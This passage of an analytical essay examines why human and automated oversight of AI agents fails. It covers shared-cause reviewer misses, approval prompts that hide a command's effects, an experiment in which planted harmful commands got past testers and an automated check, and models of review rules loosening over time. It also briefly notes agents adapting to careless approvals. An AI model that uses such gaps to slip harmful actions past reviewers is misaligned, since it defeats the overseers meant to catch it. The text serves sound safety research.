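Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions will both miss 4% if they fail independently (20% of 20%). But if 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both reviewers, such as a misleading prompt, these shared misses make up 6% of all harmful actions (30% of 20%). Each reviewer's remaining misses, 14% of harmful actions, are independent, so both miss about another 2% (14% of 14%). In total, both miss about 8%, twice as much as if all their misses were independent.

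| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 30% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6.0% |

With a shared cause, a third reviewer adds little and a fourth adds almost nothing. Removing the cause would help far more.

Engineers have long known about shared-cause failures. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to every engine without sealing rings. Extra engines protect against random failures, but not against the same mistake on each one.

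Approval prompts could cause the same problem in human oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that these prompts show the command but not its effects on the user's files, so ten developers could all approve the same harmful action for the same reason. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) similarly found that five automated approval systems that judge actions from text all tended to miss harm the text didn't reveal.

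Pairing a person with an AI checker may work better than adding another person, because the checker doesn't get tired. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss 6%. If the person is tired and spots 50%, the pair would still miss only 15%.

These figures assume independent errors, but Radpour considers correlated errors the most dangerous case, as when people defer to a mistaken AI. If the person in the example stopped checking anything the AI hadn't flagged, the pair would miss 30%, more than a rested person working alone would miss.

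Anthropic's August experiment allows a rough check of the assumption that human and automated checks fail independently. The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 planted commands and the automated check missed 116. If those misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the automated check would still let 11% of such commands through. A human backup matters most for those commands, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116. They would have caught about 16 if the misses had been independent.

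Analysts can also assume too much dependence. In another of the nuclear scenarios, some crews were late in starting an emergency method of cooling the reactor, but all of them started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had expected many of these crews to miss that later deadline as well, because they used a standard rule under which one failure makes the next more likely. NRC suggests that analysts give more weight to the new information people receive after a first failure.

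The same may be true of a second reviewer, who could catch a command the first reviewer missed by checking something different, such as a list of the files the command would change. That would probably help more than having another person read the same prompt.

### People as more than components

Some safety researchers object to treating people as components in the first place. Erik Hollnagel is one of the best known. In a set of slides, Hollnagel (2010) lists common assumptions that he wants to revise, including these:

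- analysts can describe each element's probability of failure separately;
- an element either works or fails;
- context has a limited effect that analysts can quantify.

He argues that some accidents result from combinations of normal variations in how people and equipment perform, and that no single failure explains them.

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) adds that everyday variation is also why things go right, because people adjust their work to conditions that nobody planned for. For example, a developer might skip the approval checklist but prevent a disaster by phoning a colleague about a strange command. Dulac and colleagues call this kind of behaviour unreliable but safe, since a reliable operator is one who follows the specified procedure. They cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case where following instructions contributed to the harm.

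A detection probability does not reflect many of these adjustments. Two developers might each catch half of all harmful commands, but if one of them lets the agent work only on a copy of the database, the commands that get through will do much less damage. An organisation that compared only their detection rates would treat them as equally risky.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson follows another critic, Sidney Dekker, in asking why a hazardous action made sense to the person who took it. She describes a nurse who didn't give a patient a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, the procedure was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her she now had to. The doctor was unsure who was responsible, and the electronic record didn't specify. A test of the nurse's attention or skill would probably have found nothing wrong.

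These critics disagree about the remedy. Leveson rejects Hollnagel's emphasis on learning from what goes right, because people can draw the wrong lesson from success. For example, a developer who approves a hundred commands without reading them, with no bad result, has learned only that those hundred were harmless.

Specialists in human reliability analysis can reply that they already adjust their error probabilities for context. Two large studies have checked these estimates against what people do.

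In the international study, 13 teams of analysts predicted how the 14 nuclear crews would perform, without knowing the results. Their predictions for the same task varied widely. All 14 crews isolated the leaking steam generator in the easy version of the scenario, and half failed in the hard version. Yet some teams gave low error probabilities for the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in an order that didn't match how difficult the crews found them. Some teams correctly identified the conditions that would cause trouble but didn't raise their error probabilities accordingly. No method was consistently too optimistic or too cautious, so a simple correction wouldn't have fixed the errors.

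Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, repeated the exercise with nine teams of analysts and four crews at an American plant. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions varied less and usually followed the observed order of difficulty. But teams that used the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons, which matters to a manager deciding what to fix. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes such differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance.

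Four crews are too few to test the probabilities themselves. Even if crews failed at a task half the time, all four would succeed one time in sixteen.

The two studies give some support for using human reliability analysis to rank review tasks by difficulty, for instance to decide which approval prompt to redesign first, but little reason to trust a predicted detection probability of 0.80 over one of 0.60. Both tested predictions of error in a single session, so they offer no evidence that the methods can forecast a decline over months.

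### Feedback, forgetting and incentives

One of the critics, Leveson, offers a different kind of model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. It builds on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a whole affect one another. In such models causes can form loops, whereas in a wear model they run in one direction, from load to damage to failure. *System dynamics* simulates these loops using quantities that rise and fall as they influence each other.

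It suits the gradual loosening of rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation lets 10% of its agent's actions skip review, and raises that share by 5 percentage points after every month without visible damage. The agent takes two harmful actions a month on average. Reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, and 10% of the ones that get through cause visible damage.

If no damage is visible for eight months, half of all actions will skip review, and the share of harmful actions that get through will have risen from 28% to 60%. The organisation has about an even chance of reaching this point without seeing any damage. When damage does appear, managers cut the share of actions that skip review back to 10%, and the loosening begins again. Over several years, oversight repeatedly weakens gradually and recovers suddenly, although no reviewer has become less skilled or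 attentive. A wear model fitted to the loosening phase would predict further decline and miss the recovery.

In the simulation, if audits revealed half of the harmful actions that got through, and managers responded to those as they do to damage, the chance of loosening the rules for eight months without interruption would fall to about 3%. Rewards for a clean record would have the opposite effect. Leveson cites research which found that when organisations rewarded groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, people reported fewer incidents and serious accidents increased.

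System-dynamics models are easy to draw but hard to test. The illustration uses five invented numbers, and other values would produce much the same curve. Learning and forgetting curves are simpler and suit skills that fade without practice. Incentive models better explain why skilled, rested people stop looking for rare errors, and they allow for behavior to shift suddenly when pay or the AI's error rate changes.

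| Kind of decline | Model that explains it better | What should restore oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades during a shift | Accumulated load with recovery | A break or a change of task |
| Unused skill fades over months | Learning and forgetting curve | Practice |
| Reviewers stop looking for rare errors | Incentive model | A bonus for catching planted errors |
| Rules loosen while nothing seems to go wrong | System dynamics | Audits that reveal missed harm |
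| Agents adapt to careless approvals | System dynamics | Training only on audited approvals |

All of these models can fit the same decline in test scores, so an organisation may learn more by running an experiment than by collecting more scores. It could offer a bonus to a random half of its reviewers and a few hours of practice to the rest. If scores recovered within two weeks only among the reviewers offered the bonus, lost effort would be a better explanation than lost skill.

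More than one cause can also act at once. In the earlier incentive example, a $50 bonus at a 1% error rate is enough only if a careful check always finds the error. If reviewers have lost skill and their careful checks find only half of the errors, the bonus has to rise to $100. A reviewer who doesn't get the higher bonus will check less, get less practice and lose more skill. Neither the incentive model nor the forgetting curve would capture this loop on its own.
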